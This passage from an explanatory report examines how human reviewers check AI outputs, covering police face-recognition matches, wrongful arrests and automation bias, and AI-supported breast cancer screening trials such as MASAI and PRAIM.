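| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 8.5% | 7,650 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | about 10% | about 900 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 900 | 21% | 189 |

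(The middle percentage is calculated from the d′ and response bias the researchers reported.) The strictest interval has a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest before review, and about a fortieth as many after it. So a stricter threshold still helps a great deal, though less than you would expect from the software's figures alone.

An operator has to deal with every match above its threshold, not just those in one interval. With a threshold at one in 1,000, about 8,800 false matches would survive review. At one in 100,000, between 210 and 290 would survive, which is 30 to 42 times fewer. The exact number depends on how many of the 100 highest-scoring false matches reviewers accept, which the study did not test. All these counts are probably too high, because the volunteers saw only the most difficult pairs from each interval.

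The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection, so a police force with reviewers like these would lose a third of its correct leads. Review would multiply the odds that a match is correct by about eight in the loosest interval (0.67 ÷ 0.085) but by only about three in the strictest. However, the study included only six true pairs, and they were also hard. Three-quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw were of different people, which may also have encouraged them to answer "different".

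Some algorithms made errors that were easier for people to catch. In the strictest interval, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth, as estimated from the reported d′ and bias. A buyer who compared only the software's accuracy would not notice this difference. But each figure rests on only three pairs of faces, and the ranking might change with other pairs. The study gives buyers a good reason to test an algorithm together with their own reviewers, but not enough evidence to choose among these four.

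Real reviewers often have worse pictures than those in the experiment, which were all sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. A still from a shop camera may be blurred or show half a face. Real databases are also much bigger than the experiment's database of 2,100 people, so they contain closer lookalikes. However, some kinds of training could make reviewers more accurate.

### Candidate lists and the software's answer

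White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested staff who screen Australian passport applications for fraud. The staff compared an applicant's photograph with a list of the eight most similar images that software had found in a database. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, perhaps because the officers seldom found out when they were wrong. Both groups made errors on about half the lists. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

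The examiners were right about 70% of the time, so even they would pass many errors on to the next stage. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) explains in its review of earlier work that the software in that test searched more than a million images and predates deep learning, the technique behind current face recognition.

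Clothier and colleagues found that people checked lists from newer algorithms less accurately than lists from older ones. They were less likely to pick the right person when that person was on the list, and less likely to reject everyone when the person was absent. The newer software had filled the rest of the list with closer lookalikes. It may still be worth using, since it is also more likely to put the right person on the list. To find out, an operator would have to measure how often the software and reviewer together reach the right answer.

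Longer lists also lead to more errors. When Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates, the examiners made more false identifications and found fewer of the right people with the longer lists. An operator might choose a long list to avoid leaving out the culprit, but each extra candidate is another person the examiner could wrongly identify. In the search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, the software ranked 243 faces from a database of 49 million photographs, and the examiner chose the ninth.

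Heyer and colleagues also found that quick judgements were more accurate than slow ones. People probably decide quickly when a face clearly matches or clearly doesn't, and slowly when it is hard to tell, so the finding doesn't mean that reviewers should hurry.

Reviewers at work usually know what the software has concluded, unlike the volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, and labelled some pairs with an earlier decision that the faces belonged to the same person or to different people. The labels moved ratings by about a full step on the response scale, but did not change how well the volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones. The volunteers were therefore still looking at the faces, but the labels changed how much resemblance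 they required to call a pair a match.

Signal detection theory can give a rough estimate of the effect of such a shift. If reviewers in the strictest interval had a d′ of 1.24, as before, and knowing the software's answer moved their bias by half a standard deviation towards "same", they would accept 38% of false matches instead of 21%. They would also accept 83% of true matches instead of 67%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the software's matches are false.

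The labels had the same effect whether the researchers said they came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers said they trusted people's judgements less. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's decision can therefore be influenced in the same way.

### When a witness sees the lookalike

Police often put the person they have picked into a photo lineup. In the United States, the lineup usually consists of the suspect and five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, this may not independently confirm the match, because the software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit and the witness may simply notice the same resemblance.

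Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 people at the University of Notre Dame. Participants learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men. At least a minute later, they looked through a six-person lineup, one picture at a time. Some lineups contained the man, and others contained the most similar stranger that face recognition software could find in a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The other five faces stayed the same.

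| Sixth person in the lineup | Picked this person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Closest stranger from 500 photographs | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Closest stranger from 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Closest stranger from 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

The stranger from the smallest database drew 8% of choices, little more than the 6% that the average filler drew. The stranger from the largest drew 20%, compared with 8% for the average filler. Participants were nearly seven times as likely to pick the real man as the stranger from the smallest database, but less than three times as likely to pick him as the stranger from the largest. A witness's choice is therefore weaker evidence when the suspect came from a large database, and police databases can be a thousand times larger than the largest in the experiment.

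Argueta and colleagues also conclude that people were more confident in their mistakes with the largest database, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest, and only the difference between the largest and the middle was statistically clear. The averages also include people who picked a filler.

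The experiment used only eight target faces, all Black men, and the participants were mostly comparing photographs with photographs. Someone who saw a robber for ten seconds at night would have a much weaker memory of the face. The lineups with the largest database also came in a second round, with different participants and some different faces. That may explain some of the gap, but the increase was so large that it is unlikely to explain all of it.

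In some real cases the witness had even less information. A security contractor picked Robert Williams from a lineup after watching the shop's video, but had never seen the thief in person. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, but the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy. For her lineup, police used an old driving licence photograph although a newer one existed.

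An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. This seems a better remedy than choosing fillers who look more like the suspect, which would make the lineup fairer but also make it harder for a witness to recognise a guilty suspect.

### Searches after a crime

Police departments generally require checks between the software's result and an arrest. The New York Police Department treats a match as "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". According to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), its rules require a second team member to examine the match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it.

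The department has long argued that this works. James O'Neill, then its commissioner, wrote in the New York Times in 2019 that detectives had made 7,024 requests to its Facial Identification Section in the previous year. The section returned possible matches in 1,851 cases, and 998 arrests followed. About three in four requests therefore produced no match, and nearly half of the matches returned had not led to an arrest. We would expect this if analysts rejected weak candidates and detectives looked for other evidence, but the figures do not show how many of the 998 arrests were of the right person. Amnesty International reports that, according to campaigners who obtained internal documents, the department stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 after finding the error rate too high.

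On 17 November 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation published a report on the NYPD's use of face recognition. It found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology. It also found weaknesses in the NYPD's policies and procedures, including gaps in training, oversight and record keeping (The Chief, *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*). The NYPD said it was reviewing the findings.

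Accounts differ on how often staff skipped the supervisor's check. In one article, CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, reports that the Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, and that a different unit, the Intelligence Division, skipped the check in about a third of its own searches. The article then gives the number skipped as 8,700, but that is a third of the Facial Identification Section's total. Another CaraComp article, *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), attributes all 26,000 searches to the Intelligence Division. The figure of 8,700 is therefore unreliable, though the share may be right.

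A skipped signature matters most when the search was already doubtful. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, alleged that a unit in the Intelligence Division produced matches after the main section had failed to find any. It questioned which databases that unit had used. Searching more photographs, like lowering the threshold, raises the chance of finding a lookalike when the culprit is in neither database. If the officer who receives the match doesn't know that the first search failed, the match looks stronger than it is.

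The Chief also describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025, after police used face recognition to investigate a case of public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams said that the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches tall and that he himself is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody, and his lawyer said that prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. Anyone could have found reason to doubt this match by comparing Williams's height with the description, without any skill at comparing faces. The Legal Aid Society counts seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition among the cases it has seen over five years. A defence organisation sees only some of the people police arrest, so the number can't be used to calculate an error rate.

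Robert Dillon was arrested in Florida in a similar way. Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, reported that police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's software rated Dillon a 93% match, and witnesses then picked him from a photo lineup. He lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the case. The 93% is a similarity score, but an officer could easily read it as the chance that Dillon was the man. In a large enough database, several strangers may score as high. Before the lineup, police could have looked for independent evidence of where Dillon had been that day.

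Detroit changed its rules after three misidentifications led to lawsuits. Under its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, police may not arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a lineup that directly follows one. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that they used the technology nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but police may also have lost useful leads. Nine cases are too few to tell whether the new checks catch more errors.

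### What British inspectors found

Face recognition searches in Britain also have two stages of human review. An operator verifies the match and passes it to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence. Police leaders relied on this procedure in December 2025, when they disclosed that the Police National Database's algorithm was biased. In National Physical Laboratory tests at one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

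In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the police said they were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from this bias. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces were less sure. Their association, the APCC, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

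The police inspectorate for England and Wales published its findings on the procedure in November 2026, shortly after the government set out plans for a statute in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some did too little to corroborate matches, and in a few cases officers relied on them so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

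These findings weaken the police's assurance but do not disprove it. The inspectors described a small number of bad outcomes, so most investigators may well have followed the procedure. But a biased algorithm sends reviewers more false matches of Black and Asian people, so even reviewers who are equally good with every group will wrongly accept more matches of those people. To protect every group equally, reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the false matches in the groups where the software makes the most errors. With the laboratory's figures, a reviewer who accepted one in five false matches of white people would have to accept fewer than one in 600 false matches of Black people.

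The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations. It called for clear senior oversight, staff training, and records of where images came from and who received them, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that forces complied better when using face recognition live than when searching after a crime. One likely reason is that live deployments are planned public events with a set start and end, while a detective can run a search on any working day without anyone outside the force noticing. The audits covered whether forces had proper data protection arrangements and did not test how often reviewers were right.

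### Live alerts in the street

The best published results come from live recognition. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, of which it counted ten as false, a precision of 99.5%. In a trial in Croydon, south London, staff watched fixed cameras remotely while officers waited in the street. The force reported one false alert among almost half a million people, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. South Wales Police said it had made no wrongful arrests through live recognition and had gone several years without a false alert, according to Computer Weekly.

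Some correct alerts have mattered a lot. In January 2025, cameras in south London picked out a 73-year-old registered sex offender who was walking with a six-year-old girl. Officers stopped him and established that he was breaching a court order, and a judge later jailed him for two years. The software had identified him, but no camera could have recognised the breach that made his conduct a crime.

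These results are better than those of searches after a crime for three reasons. The police choose where to put the cameras, so the pictures tend to be sharper. A watchlist has thousands of names, far fewer than the millions of photographs in a national database. The person is also present, so an officer can check a name or a document before going further.

High precision makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because people who rarely see a false alarm become readier to say "yes". With figures like London's, only about one alert in 200 would be false. The false alerts are also likely to be very good lookalikes. Even with a watchlist of only 1,000 people, ten false alerts among 3.1 million faces would mean one false alert per 310 million comparisons, a far stricter setting than any that Edakoth and colleagues tested. They expect people to do even worse at such strict settings. Their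 volunteers also had no time limit, unlike an officer in the street.

If the first glance misses a false match, officers have to catch it by talking to the person they stop, which does not always work. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that tries to prevent knife crime, after a false alert. By his account, they kept him for nearly half an hour and asked for his fingerprints although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson took the Metropolitan Police to court and lost. According to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the policy contained clear safeguards and complied with human rights law. Even under a lawful policy, officers can still trust an alert more than identity documents.

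The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. An individual officer would have struggled to spot such problems, because they show up only when someone compares the results for many people.

Police in Western Australia finished a five-month face recognition trial at the end of October 2026. They scanned 1,380,882 faces, arrested 122 people and had nine incorrect alerts, which they reported as an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes that calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). The police divided the nine errors by the total number of faces scanned, which in effect gives a false-alarm rate. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the precision,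 which is the share of alerts that are correct. Besides the arrests, alerts led officers to 146 registered sex offenders and ten people they wanted to check on. If each of those 278 outcomes came from a separate alert and there were no other correct alerts, about 3% of alerts were wrong.

Col Blanch, the police commissioner, stressed that the nine errors led to no arrests or complaints, but he also said that each had resulted in an interaction with the person. So either the officers' comparison of the two pictures caught none of the nine, or the police counted only the errors that got past it. In both cases, the single figure combines the software's error rate with the reviewers' catch rate. To separate them, a force would have to record every alert that an officer rejected before approaching anyone, and why. As in Queensland, nobody can count the misses, because the police deleted the images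 of people who raised no alert.

New Zealand supermarkets have published something closer to such a record. The grocery company Foodstuffs North Island tried live recognition in 25 stores in 2024 to find people it had banned for violence or other serious behaviour. The country's Privacy Commissioner reported in 2025 that the system had raised 1,742 alerts and that staff had confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. Staff did not pursue the other 534, almost a third of the total. They therefore filtered out a much larger share of alerts than a police officer would need to at London's precision. During the trial, the company raised its similarity threshold from 90% to 92.5% to reduce misidentifications.

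Two trained employees had to agree on each match, a safeguard that European Union law also requires for some uses. It still failed at least once, in April 2024, when staff at a store in Rotorua mistook a customer for a banned shopper even though she offered them identification. The company blamed human error. The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests one way the second check can depend on the first. Two faces will look more alike to the second employee if they know that the software and a colleague have already matched them. Asking the second employee to decide before hearing the first one's answer adds only a few seconds.

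## Reading medical images with AI

A breast screening programme eventually learns about many of its errors, whereas police rarely learn whether a face match they rejected was correct. If a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) recalls a healthy woman for further tests, those tests usually show that she has no cancer. If the radiologist misses a growing cancer, it may cause a lump before the woman's next screening, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer. Researchers can therefore count misses as well as false alarms.

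Breast cancer screening involves so many women that a trial can recruit 100,000 in under two years. European guidelines recommend that two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which gives researchers a human standard to compare AI with. Even with double reading, Germany's programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested AI in randomised trials for both.

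Hospitals combine radiologists and AI in four main ways. AI can replace the second reader, with people settling disagreements. It can sort scans, so that two people read the riskier ones and one person reads the rest. It can clear the least suspicious scans without anyone looking at them, or it can mark suspicious areas while a radiologist reads the image.

Marking is the oldest of these. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that an earlier generation of software increased false alarms so much that its use in screening could not be justified. Newer software does better. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which AI support raised the share of cancers that radiologists detected from 83% to 86% and the share of healthy women they correctly cleared from 77%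 to 79%, with almost no change in reading time.

AI does not automatically improve breast cancer screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found that, on average, AI changed neither the number of cancers detected (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07) nor the number of women recalled. The studies dated from 2017 to 2024, and some ran the AI on old scans. Larger studies of working screening programmes have since reported gains.

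### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans get each score.

One radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10. The second reader could see the first reader's decision, as is normal in that region. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the scan before turning the marks on. Roughly the riskiest 1% of scans carried an extra flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases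 to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

At least one person therefore read every scan, and the software could not recall anyone. Lång and colleagues reported what happened to the first 39,996 women in the AI group (the software gave no score for 306 of them):

| Risk score | Women | Human readers | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
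|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with the highest score had 85% of the cancers found. Sorting the scans put the second reader where a second look was most likely to matter. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, then gave results for the whole trial:

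| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In one trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial counted readings but did not time them, so the reduction in hours may differ from 44%.

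Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the place where they began. Some in situ cancers would never spread, and a woman who has surgery for one of those is harmed for no benefit. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

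Interval cancers were the trial's main test, because they show what screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met that standard but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

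These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The gap may reflect cancers that double reading would find at the next appointment, cancers that would never cause symptoms, and chance. Screening with AI found a higher share of all known cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), but finding harmless cancers also raises that share. Results from the next round of screening would help separate these explanations.

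The radiologists often overruled the software. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 490 scans carried the extra flag. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. If none of the women they didn't recall had cancer, the radiologists dismissed 301 of 354 false alarms, or 85%, despite instructions that favoured recall. They were just as selective in the full trial, where Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled 38.9% of the flagged women.

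MASAI's designers wanted the score to bias the radiologists. They expected radiologists to be more willing to recall a woman if they knew her scan was high-risk, and less willing if they knew it was low-risk. This is sensible when the scores are accurate, because people otherwise tend to miss rare targets. But if a scan showing cancer gets a score of 3, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist expects to find nothing. There was no sign of harmful automation bias in the false-alarm rate, or of a large increase in misses in the interval cancers, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the software too much as they get used to it.

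The trial tested the scores, marks and sorting together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Results also improved in Denmark after the screening programme there adopted AI. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because other things may have changed over the same period.

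### Alerts after the first reading

In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists saw some of the AI's output only after they had reached a decision. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, collected data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer labelled more than half of the scans in its list as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of those scans clear, the viewer displayed an alert, showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

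Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 scans and changed their decision on 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Researchers will learn how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct only as interval cancers appear.

An alert of this kind can only lead a radiologist to change a "no" to a "yes", so following it too readily causes false alarms, not misses. The alerts could still cause misses indirectly if radiologists looked less carefully because they expected the software to catch their mistakes.

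Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with similar recall rates. But the study was not randomised, and the unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read scans labelled normal but switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. That left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this and tested the correction in several ways, but about half of the reported gain depends on it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

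The "normal" label seems to have shortened the time radiologists spent on scans, with a median of 16 seconds for scans with the label and 30 seconds for scans with neither a label nor an alert. Among the scans that the software rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group. Automation bias could explain this gap, but so could chance or differences between the women, because the figures come from only 45 cancers and radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women.

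*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that kept the AI's opinion hidden even longer. Two people read each scan, and the screening centre decided as normal whether to recall the woman. Reviewers looked again only if the AI then disagreed with a decision not to recall. They reviewed 1,345 of 10,889 women's scans and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Ordinary screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review added about 10%.

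Fewer than one in a hundred of these alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The reviewers could cope with this because most false alarms were quick to reject. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the alerts. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, an earlier mammogram showed that nothing notable had changed. Those cases would have been much harder to dismiss with only one image.

### Clearing normal scans without human reading

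In MASAI, radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At 50 scans an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, this is about 100 hours of work per cancer. Radiologists might find more cancers by spending those hours on other patients, so leaving such scans unread can be reasonable where radiologists are scarce.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%. Radiologists in the AI group would have missed 20 cancers that they actually found, about one for every 7,700 scans left unread. The estimated detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

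A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested this arrangement on new patients. Each of the 31,301 women had her scans assessed both by ordinary double reading and by a process in which the software cleared low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI arrangement reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

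False alarms also increased. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which did not pass the trial's test of whether the increase was acceptable. The share of women recalled went from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. That is about seven additional recalls for each additional cancer detected. The increase came from ordinary mammograms, while recalls and detection both stayed stable for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

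Every woman's scan in the trial also went through double reading, so nobody depended on the software alone. A programme that stopped having radiologists read low-risk scans would lose that protection, and its staff might not notice if the software began to miss more cancers. If radiologists could find one cancer in every 5,000 cleared scans, a random audit of 10,000 would find only about two. The programme would also need to track interval cancers, which take years to appear.

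Software that reads only the image also cannot take account of symptoms the patient reports. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that clears scans without human review therefore needs a way to refer women with symptoms to a person, whatever their score.

### AI in place of the second reader

Replacing one of two human readers with AI almost halves the number of human readings but creates more disagreements for people to settle. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study that Eisemann and colleagues summarise, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

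British programmes call settling disagreements "arbitration". Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the effect of arbitration using old scans from 45,602 women at two London centres. They kept the original first reader's decision, replaced the second reader with Google's AI, and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that then needed it. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

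The AI arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. It needed 53% more arbitrations, but Warren and colleagues estimate that it would still cut total reading time by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

The study also shows that people can undo an AI's advantage. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

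Many of those decisions were understandable. Researchers had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of those 84. It had marked the cancer and nothing else for only 24. Following the AI more often would also have caused many more false alarms, since arbitration removed about 3,900 wrong recalls from the AI arrangement, along with 117 correct ones. The arbiters also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. England started a larger test in November 2026, with plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

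### When radiologists follow or reject the software wrongly

Large trials rarely show how a wrong rating affects an individual radiologist. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when the rating was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were best at resisting the wrong ratings, but even they often followed them.

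MASAI's rule against inexperienced radiologists reading alone fits this result, although experience only reduces the problem. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment shows how strongly a wrong rating can sway someone, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also give good AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. In their experiment, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it and their own judgement came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving many cases either to the AI or to a person, instead of having the person combine the AI's prediction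 with their own judgement.

The findings of the two experiments are compatible, because a radiologist can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it in cases where it is wrong.

Changing the order in which people see the information can reduce one of these problems but worsen the other. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had some veterinary radiologists record their own answer before seeing the AI's. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at recognising its mistakes.

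The screening studies do not settle whether radiologists should see the AI output before or after making their own assessment. MASAI showed the risk score first to influence radiologists, while PRAIM held its alerts back to limit automation bias. Radiologists found more cancers in both studies, but neither randomly assigned them to different orders. Holding back the output has a clear practical advantage because it leaves a record of the radiologist's initial assessment, which a hospital can use to count how often radiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the software.

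### Whether doctors lose skill

People who work with AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues found that after centres introduced AI, their doctors detected at least one adenoma in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without it than they had before.

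This is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change came within months. But the study was observational, so the decline has other possible explanations. Once AI was available, the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. Doctors may also have been busier, or may have searched less carefully without the marks they had come to expect. Less careful searching would be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability, but the harm to a patient whose growth was missed would be the same. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test all of them without it.

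MASAI offers a rough check on whether radiologists who use AI for mammography get worse at reading without it. The same radiologists read scans with and without AI throughout, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. Double reading without AI found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the first 40,000 or so. Subtracting the earlier figures from the final ones gives about 4.6 per 1,000 for the remaining 12,800. That later rate is based on only 59 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 5.9 is compatible with no decline or a substantial one. These radiologists also kept practising without AI, which they would not do at a hospital that used it for every scan.

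### What applies to other vision systems

Radiologists rejected 85% of false alarms, but an operator can't assume that its own reviewers will do the same. Radiologists have years of specialist training, and most of those in MASAI read more than 5,000 examinations a year. They also find out whether the women they recall have cancer, so they get regular feedback on their false alarms. The Australian passport officers who did no better than students at checking faces had practice but probably little feedback.

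The difference in available time is smaller than it may seem. The German radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on an ordinary scan, no more than the staffing example allowed for an alert, but 99 seconds on scans in the safety net. A reviewer of traffic photographs could also spend longer on some images if the queue allowed it, but a police officer watching someone walk away could not.

Known outcomes are the hardest advantage to reproduce, because an offence that the software missed does not appear in a registry two years later. If the road authority introduced sorting like MASAI's, its workload could fall by half, but without such a record it would not know whether it was missing more offences. MASAI's safety also depended on a person reading the low-risk scans, whereas nobody looks at the images that Queensland's software discards.

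Even within medicine, results do not always carry over from one setting to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* estimates that the software gives a scan with cancer a higher score than a scan without 89% of the time on average, but that the figure in a new programme could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when hospitals ran Google's system on new scans at 12 British sites, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. A road authority that installs new cameras should expect the same problem.

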